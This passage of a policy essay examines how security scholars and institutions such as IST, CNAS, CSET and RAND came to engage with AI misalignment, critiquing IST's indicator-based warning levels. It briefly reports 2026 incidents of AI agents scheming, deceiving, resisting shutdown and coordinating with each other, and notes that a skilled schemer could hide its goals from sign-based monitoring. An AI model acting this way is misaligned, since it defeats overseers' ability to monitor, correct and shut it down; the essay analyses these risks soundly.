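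IST could defend its grade in two ways. First, the agents misbehaved during tests with some safeguards switched off, so it is debatable whether these were incidents in real use. Second, Verma explains that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening, and in the summer they could. That is a sensible dividing line, but reversibility is separate from the number of indicators. A single agent in a sealed test might scheme, deceive and resist shutdown at once and still be easy to switch off.

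The grade dates from 6 August, before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports and before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. More incidents of the same kind would strengthen the case for Level 3.

A deeper problem is that the borrowed method relies on visible signs. A country preparing an invasion has to move tanks and fuel, which satellites can photograph. An AI system that schemes well may show no signs, so a low level could mean that AI systems are behaving or that one of them is hiding its goals. IST recognises part of this difficulty and wants continuous monitoring after release because one-off tests will not be enough.

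The indicators can also be too broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count coding assistants that write insecure software as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12 percent of AI-generated files. Many of those vulnerabilities are probably ordinary errors. IST seems to be classing malfunctions as wrong objectives here, the reverse of what CSET did.

IST's example shows that people can start from nuclear command and reach the misalignment argument. The summer's incidents cannot explain this, because the February report came before them. The familiar framework may not be the reason either. The idea of working on loss of control came from a group of technical and policy experts in April 2025, and the report's acknowledgments include several alignment researchers. Talking to these people may have mattered more than training in strategy.

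### Where Scharre, Toner and Horowitz went next

Scharre, Toner and Horowitz agreed on most of what they discussed on a 2021 panel, but their views have since diverged.

In 2016 Scharre mentioned AGI only in a footnote, and in 2019 he wrote that there was no need to fear a robot uprising. In 2026 he contributed a chapter to Brands's book called "The AGI Moment", with a subtitle about strategies and recommendations for an uncertain future. He has clearly turned his attention to AGI, but it is less clear that he has changed his mind about misalignment. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter, alongside Fearon's, for the sceptical point about procurement and production.

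His institution's position has shifted too. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, a description of its main AI project, lists future misalignment and loss of control among the risks the project studies, alongside nuclear stability and competition with China. Yet in July 2025 CNAS had promoted The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), which praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan. Funding may explain some of the shift, since the project's funder, Coefficient Giving, is a major supporter of AI safety research.

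On the panel, Toner worried mainly that dangerous weapons would spread to smaller countries and groups, and that armed forces would feel pressed to act at machine speed. In August 2026 she gave the New York Times an interview about AI systems that hack, deceive people and coordinate with one another, and about whether companies can still monitor and control them. CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) takes its title from the interview. But her case is a poor test of whether the escalation framing leads people to the misalignment argument. She had co-written CSET's papers on specification in 2021 and later sat on OpenAI's board, so she knew the argument long before the summer's incidents gave her and the newspapers a reason to discuss it.

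Horowitz, by contrast, published *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* in 2025 with Lauren Kahn, his co-author on automation bias. The essay argues that the limits of current AI make superintelligence unlikely in the near term, and that the United States should spread existing AI through government and industry, as China is doing. This follows from what he said on the panel, where he called AI a general-purpose technology and remarked that nobody had arms control for electricity. If AI resembles electricity, the country that uses it most widely will gain most, and nobody needs to ask whether AI has goals of its own.

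Parts of Horowitz and Kahn's forecast now look wrong, given how quickly AI has advanced since. But they could be wrong about the pace and still be right that a fixation on AGI distracts governments from work they could do now. In their subtitle, they also warn that America is falling behind in "the real AI race", so even an essay sceptical about superintelligence can add to the talk of a race that worries Ó hÉigeartaigh.

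Other security scholars are divided in the same way. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement about AGI. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University's press, argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI at all. His argument implies that the escalation framing would fail too.

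Edward Geist may be the most interesting case. In 2018 he and Lohn set superintelligence aside as having little relevance to nuclear war. In March 2026 he and four co-authors published a RAND paper that tries to join the two arguments. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker et al., 2026) argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful agency alongside it and rival powers stay stable enough to make that possible. Each condition depends on the other. The paper does not prove that Geist changed his mind because of his work on deterrence, since eight years of progress in AI would be enough to explain a change.

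These cases can show that the escalation framing does not determine what a person concludes about misalignment. Three people who shared a stage, a vocabulary and most of their recommendations reached at least two different conclusions. The cases can also show that someone with a background in security can take up the misalignment argument, which some pessimists might have doubted.

They cannot show that the framing caused anything. Toner gave her interview after the incidents, which also changed the minds of people who had never read about escalation. Cases from before the summer avoid this problem but have others. For instance, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress together with security experts that winter to discuss misuse, proliferation and loss of control, but its partner was the Future of Life Institute, which already campaigned on AI risk. People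 who write prominent essays are also a small and unusual sample.

A fairer test, which nobody seems to have done, would compare analysts who had worked on escalation with similar analysts who had worked on something else, such as trade. If 30 percent of each group took up the misalignment argument after the summer of 2026, the escalation framing would have made no visible difference. If 50 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second did, the optimists would have some evidence for their view, and the reverse would support the pessimists.
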